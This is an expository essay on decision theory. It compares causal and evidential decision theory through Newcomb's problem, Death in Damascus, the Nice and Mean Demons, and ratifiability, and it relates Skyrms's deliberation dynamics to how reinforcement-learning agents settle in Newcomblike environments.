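# Deliberation dynamics and ratifiability as a model of where learning agents settle in Newcomblike problems

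## Newcomblike problems and two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In a Newcomblike problem, the outcome depends both on what the agent does and on some other fact that correlates with its choice, such as a prediction of what it would do. The name comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Two well-known rules of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), give opposite answers to that puzzle.

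Newcomblike problems contain a feedback loop. As an agent grows more confident that it will choose an option, it gains evidence about what the predictor expected, and this evidence can change which option looks best. Philosophers call the study of this loop deliberation dynamics. Learning programs can face a similar loop, because what a program has learned to do so far may affect the rewards it receives. Either process may settle on the act that CDT recommends, the act that EDT recommends or a mixture of acts, or it may never settle. The outcome depends largely on ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has made it.

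### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem has acts, the options open to the agent, and states, the ways the world might be that affect the result. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The utility u(A, K) measures how much the agent wants the outcome of doing act A in state K. In the examples below, utility is an amount of money or a number of points.

Since the agent does not know the state, it values an act by averaging over the possible outcomes, with a weight for each state. The choice of weights can affect which act has the higher value. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Not studying is worth more to her given either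 result, but she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she does not. With those weights, studying has a value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study.

EDT applies this method everywhere. The evidential value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) u(A, K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of state K on the condition that the agent does A, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The causal value is

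U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

and here the weights are the agent's present probabilities for the states, the same for every act. This only makes sense if the act has no influence on which state obtains. "The student passes" fails that test. The philosopher David Lewis, whose version of CDT this is, took the states to be dependency hypotheses: full statements of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its acts. "She would pass if she studied and fail otherwise" is a statement of that kind. In a problem with a predictor, the prediction itself can serve as the state, since it lies in the past.

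The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they used V for how good the news of an act would be and U for how well the act would serve the agent's goals. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) states the same contrast statistically. The evidential quantity is the average utility among agents who actually do A, while the causal quantity is what the average utility would be if an outside intervention made every agent do A. CDT has several other formulations, which agree in the problems described here.

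### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this and trusts the predictor.

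Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case out for a predictor that is right 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

An evidential agent (one that follows EDT) takes one box. To find each act's causal value, let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. Then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for every p, so a causal agent takes both boxes and does not need to know how accurate the predictor is.

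The causal formula can give the wrong values if the agent can influence which state holds. Suppose someone uses the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula then gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, which are the evidential values. These states are unsuitable because the agent can influence whether the prediction is right. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the agent can make the prediction wrong by taking both boxes.

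The usual argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would signal "take both" whether the box was full or empty, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it. The textbook chapter compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer on average than people in economy, but not because they bought the ticket. On this view, one-boxers had a better pair of options than two-boxers and took the worse of the two. Sjölander notes that decades of debate over this and similar problems have produced no consensus.

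The arithmetic is easier in smaller units. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a conference paper from 2021, use these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Let the predictor be right with probability a, whichever act the agent chooses. Then V(one box) = 10a and V(both boxes) = 5a + 15(1 − a) = 15 − 10a. One-boxing has the higher value when 20a is greater than 15, so an evidential agent takes one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 75%. At 90% the values are 9 and 6; at 60% they are 6 and 9. A causal agent takes both boxes at any accuracy, because that is worth 5 more in each column. In the dollar version the evidential threshold is just above 50%, because the extra thousand dollars is small compared with the million-dollar prize.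 In the small units the extra box is worth half as much as the prize, so the predictor must be more accurate before an evidential agent will leave it behind.

A Newcomblike problem does not require a predictor. Suppose two prisoners think so much alike that each is 80% confident the other will make the same choice. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Silence has an evidential value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, against 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 for confessing, so a prisoner who maximizes evidential value stays silent. A prisoner who maximizes causal value confesses, because neither prisoner can influence the other's choice and confessing shortens the sentence whatever the partner does.

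### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem one act is better in every state, so CDT's answer is simple. Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which neither act is. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting because the appointment book listed that city. Death draws up the book weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if it lists the city he is in. In the decision problem, he knows this while he is still deciding whether to go.

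In the symmetric version escape is worth 10 and death 0:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

If q is the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo, the causal values are U(Damascus) = 10q and U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − q). If the predictions are 90% accurate and he decides to go to Aleppo, his decision is evidence about the book, so q rises to 0.9, making Damascus worth 9 and Aleppo 1. If he then decides to stay in Damascus, q falls to 0.1 and the values swap. Whichever city he decides on, the other then looks better, a condition called decision instability. He has no reason to change his mind only when q = 1/2, where the cities are tied. EDT does not help him choose either, because both acts have an evidential value of 1.

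The symmetry hides some things, and writers have broken it in various ways. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, suggests an incentive against travel. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, takes one point off both outcomes of fleeing, so that Aleppo pays 9 or −1. Bell and colleagues instead make Aleppo the less terrible place to meet Death:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
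|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 5 |

Staying is still worth 10q, but going is now worth 10(1 − q) + 5q = 10 − 5q. The two are equal at q = 2/3, where each is worth about 6.67. With 90% accuracy, a man who has decided on Aleppo finds Damascus worth 9 and Aleppo 5.5. A man who has decided on Damascus finds Damascus worth 1 and Aleppo 9.5. So neither decision is stable here either, although Aleppo is never worth less than 5. If the predictor's accuracy were below 2/3, however, a decision for Aleppo would leave q below 2/3, and the man would have no reason to regret it.

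The evidential agent does not have this difficulty. At 90% accuracy V(Damascus) = 1 and V(Aleppo) = 5.5, and Aleppo has the higher value at every accuracy above zero. The man can expect to meet Death in either city, so he may as well go where the payoff for doing so is higher. By the same reasoning, an evidential agent stays in Damascus under Khan's payoffs, where travel brings a small loss and no compensation. The payoffs therefore matter when comparing different authors' results, even for problems with the same name.

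Newcomb's problem contains the same kind of evidence without the instability. A causal agent who leans toward two-boxing becomes more pessimistic about the opaque box. But as Armendt points out, this pessimism gives the agent no reason to think one-boxing would be better. Both acts lose the same amount of value, so two-boxing remains better by 5.

### Acts and policies

So far the predictor has forecast an act, such as taking one box, with some fixed accuracy. A predictor might instead forecast a policy, which is a set of probabilities from which the agent draws its act, such as taking one box with probability 0.7 and both with probability 0.3. In an environment with more than one situation, a policy gives such probabilities for every situation.

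Bell and colleagues think that the forecast of a policy is the more realistic assumption for AI systems. A program can pick its acts with a pseudo-random number generator, which makes the single act hard to foresee, while anyone who has the source code can work out the probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the policy takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. This changes the sums. Taking one box pays 10x on average and taking both pays 15x + 5(1 − x) = 5 + 10x. The average reward of the whole policy is

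x × 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

Under any given policy, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. Yet always one-boxing is the best policy, with a reward of 10, and always two-boxing is the worst, with a reward of 5.

The dispute over Newcomb's problem is partly about which of these two facts should guide the choice. Causal decision theorists can accept both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two sides, in which a rational person who has the chance to prepare should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the predictor responds to that disposition. On this view, one-boxing may still be irrational once the boxes are in place.

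The paper's everyday example is a self-driving car that chooses each morning at random between a careful and an aggressive style, without other drivers being able to tell which. Careful days bring fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, and the comparison favours the careful style. The manufacturer then sells many cars with that style built in. People learn that these cars always yield, so they cut them off and refuse them right of way. Trips become much longer, and some of the safety gain disappears. The morning experiment could not have revealed this, because it measured the effect of the act with the policy held constant. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in general terms. In the standard models of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and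 error), the environment responds to the current situation and the action. In a policy-dependent environment, the rewards or the situations that follow can depend directly on the policy, for instance because users or markets have formed expectations about it.

### What it means to settle

A deliberating agent faces one decision and observes no outcome or reward until it acts. It has an act credence for each option, which is the probability it gives to ending up doing that act. Huttegger, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describes a loop in which act credences are evidence about the state, the new state probabilities change the expected utilities, and the agent adjusts its act credences in response. Deliberation has settled when repeating the loop would change nothing. The agent may then be certain of one act, or it may still be undecided, as the man in Damascus is when both cities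 look equally good to him.

A learning agent faces the same problem over many rounds. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy in favour of acts that have earned high rewards. The predictor (or the other drivers) responds to the new policy, so the next rewards come from a somewhat different environment. Learning has settled when the policy converges, meaning that its probabilities approach fixed values as the rounds go on. If the policy settles in between, the agent goes to one city on some days and to the other on the rest, which is different from being undecided.

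A learner of this sort need not calculate U or V, or represent a predictor at all, so calling it a causal or evidential agent would imply too much about how it works. We can apply the labels to its policy instead. A policy is CDT-like if it is best when the prediction is held fixed, and EDT-like if it is best when the prediction varies with the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the CDT-like policy always takes both boxes and the EDT-like policy always takes one.

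The two descriptions can also fit a single policy. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, let Death foresee the policy, and let y be the policy's probability of going to Aleppo. Staying then yields 10y and going yields 10 − 5y, so the policy averages 20y − 15y². This average peaks at about 6.67 when y = 2/3, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo and 0 for always staying. At y = 2/3 the two cities also yield the same amount, so no other policy would do better with the prediction held fixed. The two descriptions agree here only because the agent can mix. If it must choose a city outright, going to Aleppo is best when the prediction varies with the choice, and yields 5. But with the prediction held fixed at Aleppo, staying in Damascus would have yielded 10.

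## Ratifiability: choices that stay best once made

Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem still looks best once the agent has decided on it, so it is ratifiable. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983 to try to repair EDT.

### Jeffrey's repair of evidential decision theory

Jeffrey had set out EDT in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted a theory that used no causal notions but could handle problems in which the states depend on the act. He treated acts as propositions that the agent can make true and that have probabilities like any other proposition. Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one to choose, so for the second edition he looked for a rule that would favour two-boxing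 without mentioning causes.

Jeffrey's rule was to make ratifiable decisions, or "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, describes how Jeffrey applied it to two prisoners who think alike. Each serves four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Jeffrey separated the final decision to confess from the act of confessing, because something such as a stroke could prevent the act after the decision was made. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess. His decision is evidence that the other has probably decided the same, and whether he then carries it out is no further evidence. Confessing is therefore worth nearly −4 to him and silence nearly −10. If he has instead decided on silence, the other is probably silent too, so confessing is worth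 nearly 0 and silence nearly −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so only confessing is ratifiable, and the revised evidential rule agrees with CDT.

This works only if a failure to carry out the decision would tell the prisoner nothing about his partner. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever stopped one prisoner from confessing would probably stop the other as well. If a prisoner decided to confess but stayed silent, his silence would then suggest that his partner had stayed silent too. Whichever he decides, silence is worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so only silence is ratifiable. Sobel finds it hard to believe that both prisoners would have strokes at once, but the case only has to be possible. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, so the case turned him against his own rule.

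In *Decision*, a later book chapter, Jeffrey accepts that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he doubted that Newcomb's problem was a decision problem at all, because the usual story gives too much information. If the agent is 90% sure of the prediction given either act, and 90% sure of the act given either prediction, its probability for one-boxing must be exactly 1/2. Deliberation is supposed to change that probability, but here it cannot do so unless some of the 90% figures change too.

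### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms gave the idea a precise form by using causal values and dropping the distinction between deciding and doing. Let U(B | A) be the causal value that act B would have if the agent learned that it was going to do A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) u(B, K)

As before, the agent cannot influence the states K. Their probabilities, however, are now the ones that the agent would have after learning A. The definition is then:

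A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

When B is A itself, the sum is the evidential value from the previous section, so V(A) = U(A | A). Here are the values for Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs and a predictor who is right 90% of the time:

| | Supposing the agent takes one box | Supposing the agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one box | 9 | 1 |
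| Value of both boxes | 14 | 6 |

An evidential agent compares the value of taking one box if it takes one, which is 9, with the value of taking both if it takes both, which is 6. The ratifiability test instead compares the two acts within a column, which holds fixed what the agent supposes it will do. If it supposes it will take one box, taking both would be worth 14 rather than 9, so one-boxing fails. If it supposes it will take both, taking one would be worth 1 rather than 6, so two-boxing passes. Two-boxing is worth 5 more in each column however accurate the predictor is, so it is always the only ratifiable act.

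Applying this definition requires judging which states the agent can't influence, so it doesn't avoid causal notions as Jeffrey had hoped. Skyrms points out that once this judgment is made, the simplest way to find the right act is to maximize causal value directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce made a similar complaint in 2007, arguing that the motivation for ratifiability is itself causal. Skyrms thought the concept mattered for other reasons, mainly for what it reveals about agents that have beliefs about their own choices.

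### Ratifiable acts at the moment of choice

Causal values can change during deliberation, but in the simplest case no alternative has a higher causal value than a ratifiable act when the agent has to act. In this case, the agent picks a ratifiable act A, becomes certain that it will do A, and updates its beliefs on that fact alone. The causal value of any act B is then U(B | A), and because A is ratifiable, none of these values is higher than U(A | A).

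Deliberation might also change the agent's opinion about what its acts indicate, and so shift the probabilities P(K | A) of states given acts. An act that was ratifiable at the start may then stop being so. Skyrms proved that the chosen act still has the highest causal value at the moment of choice if these probabilities change continuously and the act remains ratifiable for some stretch of time leading up to that moment.

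Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent ends up certain of A but some other act B has a higher causal value. Since the agent is certain of A, learning A would change nothing, so U(B) = U(B | A) and U(A) = U(A | A). Then U(B | A) is greater than U(A | A) at the end. Both quantities change continuously, so U(B | A) must also have been greater just before the end. But then A was not ratifiable at that time, which contradicts the assumption.

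The theorem applies to an agent that settles on a ratifiable act. It doesn't guarantee that such an act exists or that the agent will find one.

### The ratifiability lemma

Suppose an agent will receive some information and then choose the act with the highest causal value. It knows this, and it knows which act it would choose after each possible piece of information, including how it would break a tie. By Skyrms's ratifiability lemma, such an agent is already certain that it will choose a ratifiable act.

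The example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella shows why. She will take it if the forecast is for rain or showers, and leave it at home if the forecast is for sun. Taking it is best given a forecast of rain and given a forecast of showers. It is therefore also best if she knows only that the forecast was one or the other, because the value of each option is then an average of its values under the two forecasts, with the same weights for both options. Knowing that she will take the umbrella is equivalent to knowing that the forecast was for rain or showers, so taking it is best on the supposition that she takes it. The same reasoning applies to any act she might choose, so she must give every unratifiable act a probability of zero.

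Skyrms allows that the information may come from thinking alone, provided that thinking gives the agent something new to take into account.

Given these assumptions, an agent facing Newcomb's problem knows itself well enough to be certain from the start that it will take both boxes, because two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. The evidential value of one-boxing is then undefined, since it depends on probabilities conditional on an act to which the agent assigns probability zero. EDT can evaluate only two-boxing, so it cannot disagree with CDT. The metatickle defence of EDT also relies on self-knowledge, but of the agent's beliefs and desires. If an agent is unsure whether it will maximize causal value, it can still assign a positive probability to one-boxing, and the conflict between EDT and CDT remains.

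### The Nice Demon: more than one ratifiable act

Skyrms's Nice Demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act. The agent is certain that the prediction is right.

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the agent is going to choose Act 1, then Act 1 is worth 1 and Act 2 is worth 0. If it is going to choose Act 2, then Act 2 is worth 2 and Act 1 is worth 0. Both acts are ratifiable, although the agent is better off if it is going to choose Act 2.

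The agent in Skyrms's example starts out 90% confident that it will choose Act 1. The causal value of Act 1 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the causal value of Act 2 is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Their evidential values are 1 and 2, respectively. So CDT favours Act 1 and EDT favours Act 2, while the ratifiability test does not favour either act.

Skyrms used the Nice Demon to show that the two theories can still disagree at the end of deliberation, contrary to what some philosophers had hoped. Once an agent is certain of one act, the evidential value of the others is undefined, so the best available comparison uses the values that V approaches as the agent closes in on its choice. Skyrms also required deliberation to be coherent, meaning that nobody could use the agent's changing opinions to sell it a set of bets on which it is bound to lose.

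In this problem, coherence prevents the agent from ever doubting the demon. If the agent did come to doubt it, a bettor could buy a bet on "the demon is wrong" for nothing at the start and sell it back later at a profit. The evidential values therefore stay at 1 and 2 up to the moment of choice. If the agent ends with Act 1, the causal values are 1 and 0; if it ends with Act 2, they are 0 and 2. Neither pair matches the evidential values. So if the probabilities of states given acts change continuously, no coherent model of deliberation can make the evidential and causal values agree in the limit from every starting point.

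The theorem is about the values. An agent that ends with Act 2 would rank the acts the same way under both theories, but if it ends with Act 1, the rankings differ as well. Skyrms adds that a defender of eventual agreement could still deny that these starting beliefs are reasonable for this kind of agent.

Sobel's Popcorn Problem is an everyday case with a similar structure. A man in a cinema would like some popcorn but is nearly sure that the stand has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to the stand if and only if the message influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, and staying strong evidence that there is none. Both acts are ratifiable by Skyrms's definition, but Sobel thinks the man should obviously stay, because he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn. Jeffrey's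 original version of the test does worse. Under natural assumptions about what might make the man act against his decision, going is ratifiable and staying is not.

### The Mean Demon: no ratifiable act

The Mean Demon also predicts perfectly, but it punishes the act that it predicted.

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

If the agent supposes that it will do either act, the other would carry no penalty, so neither is ratifiable, as in Death in Damascus with an accurate prediction. An agent that met the assumptions of the ratifiability lemma would be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. Since there is none, no agent facing this demon can have the self-knowledge that the lemma assumes.

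Skyrms found that a slightly weaker assumption, that the agent knows it will maximize causal value but not how it will break ties, is just barely consistent. Let x be the agent's probability for Act 1, which is also its probability that the demon predicted Act 1. The causal values of Acts 1 and 2 are −50x and −100(1 − x), which are equal when x = 2/3. The agent can then be certain of choosing a best act without knowing which act it will choose. At any other value of x, one act is better, so the agent would have to be certain of doing it, but that certainty would make it the worse act.

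Letting the agent randomize can give it a ratifiable option, but only if, among other things, randomizing carries no penalty and the demon cannot predict the result.

### Equilibrium in games

The Nice Demon and the agent are in effect playing a coordination game, in which both gain when their choices match. Such games often have several equilibria. The Mean Demon gains what the agent loses, and zero-sum games like this may have no equilibrium in which both players choose definite acts. Ratifiability resembles Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the strategies of the others. A ratifiable act is best given what choosing it reveals about the state, and in a game the state is what the other players do.

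The closest match is with correlated equilibrium, a more general concept from the economist Robert Aumann. Imagine that a chance device picks a combination of acts and privately tells each player which act to take. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which each player can yield or stand firm:

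| | Column yields | Column stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row stands firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The device picks one of the three combinations other than 0, 0 with equal probability. If Row is told to yield, Column is equally likely to yield or stand firm, so yielding is worth 4 to Row and standing firm 3.5. If Row is told to stand firm, Column must be yielding, so standing firm is worth 7 and yielding 6. Each player therefore obeys and gets 5 on average. In the Nash equilibrium where both players randomize independently, each gets only about 4.67 on average.

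In Skyrms's notation, U(yield | yield) is 4 and U(stand firm | yield) is 3.5, so yielding is ratifiable. Standing firm is also ratifiable, since U(stand firm | stand firm) is 7 and U(yield | stand firm) is 6. Being instructed to do an act plays the same role here as supposing that one will do it.

Aumann proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium if the players start with the same probabilities, their opinions differ only because they have learned different things, and each always chooses the best act given what she knows. They don't need a coin toss or any other randomizing device, because the probabilities describe how uncertain the other players are about each choice. Skyrms noticed that the ratifiability lemma explains this result. Each player is certain that she will do a ratifiable act, so she would have no reason to switch if someone told her in advance which one it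 was. If the players also know from the start what they are going to do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

A learning program's policy can meet a related condition even if the program has no beliefs about itself. In Aumann's and Skyrms's arguments, however, the equilibrium comes from what the players know about their own and each other's rationality.

### Requirement or by-product

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent ought to choose ratifiable acts. William Harper thought it should. According to *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018), Harper regarded problems without a ratifiable act as pathological and was content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Skyrms held that ratifiability is appropriate in some situations but not others. For instance, an agent that sees it is facing the Mean Demon may as well ignore ratifiability and take the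 act that currently has the highest causal value, even though it expects to regret the choice.

Silence in difficult cases may be tolerable, but sometimes the rule picks a bad act. The online essay *Back to ratificationism?* adapts an example of this from Skyrms's earlier work. An agent may open a black box, open a white box or open neither. A nearly perfect predictor has filled the boxes as follows:

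| | Predicted black | Predicted white | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Open neither | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |

If the agent supposes that it opens the black box, opening the white one would have been far better, and vice versa. Opening neither is ratifiable, because on that supposition both boxes are empty and a cent is better than nothing. It is the only ratifiable act, yet by opening a box the agent could be almost certain of getting at least a dollar. This is a strong objection to requiring ratifiability. The essay's proposed remedy is to count being undecided between the two boxes as a further option, which would also be ratifiable and much more valuable. But that amounts to admitting that the rule fails when the three acts are the only options.

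Weakening the rule helps in some cases but not in others. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) considers two principles about regret. The strong one forbids any act that the agent knows it will regret choosing. The weak one forbids such an act only if the agent has an alternative it would not regret. The weak principle permits a choice against the Mean Demon, where the agent would regret every act. It does not help with the boxes, because the agent would not regret opening neither box.

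Joyce's account explains the appeal of ratifiability without making it a rule. He discusses Andy Egan's case of an agent deciding whether to shoot a king. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. A brain lesion causes people to miss and also gives them the nerve to shoot. In the relevant population 30% have the lesion; 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. With the probability of the lesion at 30%, shooting has a causal value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But supposing the agent shoots, that probability rises to 75% and the value of shooting falls to −5. Supposing the agent refrains, the probability falls to 12.5% and shooting would be worth 7.5. Neither act is ratifiable, because supposing that the agent does either one makes the other worth more.

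Egan presented this as a counterexample to CDT, arguing that CDT recommends shooting when the rational choice is to refrain. Joyce replies that an agent should always evaluate acts by their causal values, but should act on those values only once they take account of all the available evidence about what its acts would cause and are consistent with its being confident that it will do what is best. The value of 4 meets neither condition. It depends on the agent's belief that it will probably not shoot, and it ignores the evidence that shooting now looks better to the agent. Once the agent has taken everything into account, the two acts are equally good, and Joyce allows it to do either, even one it will regret. Halpern agrees that some regret afterwards does not make the choice wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius thinks that such regret does count against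 the act's rationality.

The ratifiability lemma fits better with Joyce's view than with Harper's. It shows that agents with enough self-knowledge expect to make ratifiable choices, and it derives this from their maximizing causal value, without a separate rule to prefer ratifiable acts. When no act is ratifiable, the agent lacks some of the self-knowledge that the lemma assumes, but its choice is not necessarily irrational.

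### Stability and the Sure Thing Principle

Some philosophers still want a theory whose advice does not change as the agent makes up its mind. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, describes their objection that CDT may permit an act and then stop permitting it as soon as the agent decides to perform it.

In Gallow's example, Three Doors, door P pays $100 and door X costs $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to choose X, and otherwise nothing. Q has the highest causal value for an agent nearly certain it will choose X, but if the agent then chooses Q, it gets nothing. Only P is ratifiable, and Gallow thinks that anyone looking for a stable theory should want it to favour P.

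He calls a theory stable if it can rank all the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, so that act credences make no difference. EDT is stable in this sense. So is the graded version of ratifiability that Gallow and David Barnett developed separately, at least for a choice between two acts. It scores A by U(A | A) − U(B | A) and B by U(B | B) − U(A | B), and ranks the act with the higher score first. This gives an answer even when the simple test does not. With the Nice Demon, Act 2 ranks first because it scores 2 and Act 1 scores 1. With the Mean Demon, Act 1 ranks first because it scores −50 and Act 2 scores −100.

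However, Gallow proved that, given two mild assumptions, no stable theory can satisfy a causal form of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. The principle concerns an event that the agent cannot influence. If two acts are equally rational supposing the event does not happen, the agent can ignore that possibility and compare them supposing it does. For example, someone deciding whether to bet that the world will end tonight can ignore the possibility that it does end, because then nobody will pay. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle. Gallow's first assumption is that an act is irrational if every alternative is guaranteed to turn out better than the act possibly could. The second is that an agent with no special attitude to risk treats an expected amount like a certain one.

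His proof uses a problem in which the agent chooses between acts A and B. Whichever act the agent chooses, there is a 10% chance that A yields 1 and B yields 0. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has arranged for the chosen act to yield 0 and the other to yield 1. Given the first case, A is better. Given the second, the acts are in the same position, so a stable theory must rank them equally. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that A is better overall.

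Supposing the agent chooses A, the expected value of A is 0.1 and that of B is 0.9. Supposing it chooses B, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Gallow shows that a stable theory obeying the principle must allow us to rescale the values under either supposition. We could add a state in which both acts are worth the same, and make it more likely under one supposition than the other. This would change the expected values, but the principle requires the agent to ignore the new state. So we may subtract 0.1 from both values under the supposition of A and divide by 0.8, which gives 0 for A and 1 for B. The chosen act is now worth 0 and the other 1 under either supposition, so the theory must rank A and B equally, which contradicts its earlier ranking of A above B.

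Graded ratifiability avoids the contradiction by violating the principle. Suppose that whichever act the agent chooses pays 0 and the other would have paid 1, so both acts score −1. Then add a state in which both acts pay 0, with a probability of 10% if the agent chooses A and zero if it chooses B. A's score rises to −0.9, so A is now preferred, even though the new state gives the agent no reason to favour either act.

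Gallow concludes that we must either accept instability or give up the Sure Thing Principle. But accepting instability is not enough to keep the principle. The accounts of deliberation that Skyrms and Joyce defend can give different advice depending on which act the agent was leaning toward at the start, so they are unstable in Gallow's sense, and he notes that they also violate the principle.

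## How credence about one's own choice moves during deliberation

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) modeled the loop between act credences and causal values in detail. In this model an agent makes up its mind gradually. Each time it works out the values, it becomes a little more confident that it will do the better act. An evidential agent can deliberate the same way, using V in place of U, but it may end up with different credences about what it will do.

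### The loop step by step

In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, the man gets 10 if he avoids Death, 5 if they meet in Aleppo and 0 if they meet in Damascus. Suppose that Death's appointment book is never wrong, and let x be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Each round of deliberation has three steps:

1. He uses his act credence to find the probability of each prediction. Since the book always matches what he does, his probability that it lists Aleppo is also x.
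2. He uses this probability to find the causal values. Staying is worth 10x, and going is worth 10 − 5x.
3. He raises his credence in the act that is worth more.

If x is 0.5, Aleppo is worth 7.5 and Damascus 5, so his credence in Aleppo goes up. If x is 0.8, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 8, so it goes down.

With an imperfect predictor, only the first step is different. If the book is right 90% of the time, the probability that it lists Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). The man continues to believe the book is 90% accurate, whatever he comes to think about his own choice. As Armendt notes, this applies Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from uncertain evidence, in which the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change.

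### Rules that seek the good

The third step does not specify how far the credence should move. Skyrms allowed many rules, but required them to "seek the good". Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, states the condition in terms of the status quo, which is the agent's present state of indecision. Its value is the average of the acts' causal values, weighted by the act credences:

U(SQ) = Σ P(A) U(A)

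A rule seeks the good if it raises the credence of an act only when that act is worth more than the status quo, and raises the total credence of all such acts. With two acts, this means that the better act gains credence and nothing changes if the acts are tied. Huttegger calls this two-act version Skyrms's law of motion.

One such rule is the replicator rule, which comes from evolutionary biology. There it describes how a type of animal becomes more common when it reproduces faster than the average. Applied to deliberation, it is

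dP(A)/dt = P(A) [U(A) − U(SQ)]

where t is the time spent deliberating. Harper uses a version with separate steps, in which the agent multiplies P(A) by U(A)/U(SQ). This requires the payoffs to be positive or zero.

The Nash map is based on a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let g(A) be the amount by which act A is worth more than the status quo, or zero if it is not worth more. The new credence in A is then

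[k P(A) + g(A)] / [k + Σ g(B)]

where the sum covers all the acts, including A. The constant k sets the speed. With a large k, the old credences dominate the formula and the agent changes its mind slowly.

The replicator rule multiplies each credence by a factor, so a credence of zero stays at zero however good the act looks. The rule therefore seeks the good only while the agent gives every act some chance. The Nash map, by contrast, can raise an act's credence from zero.

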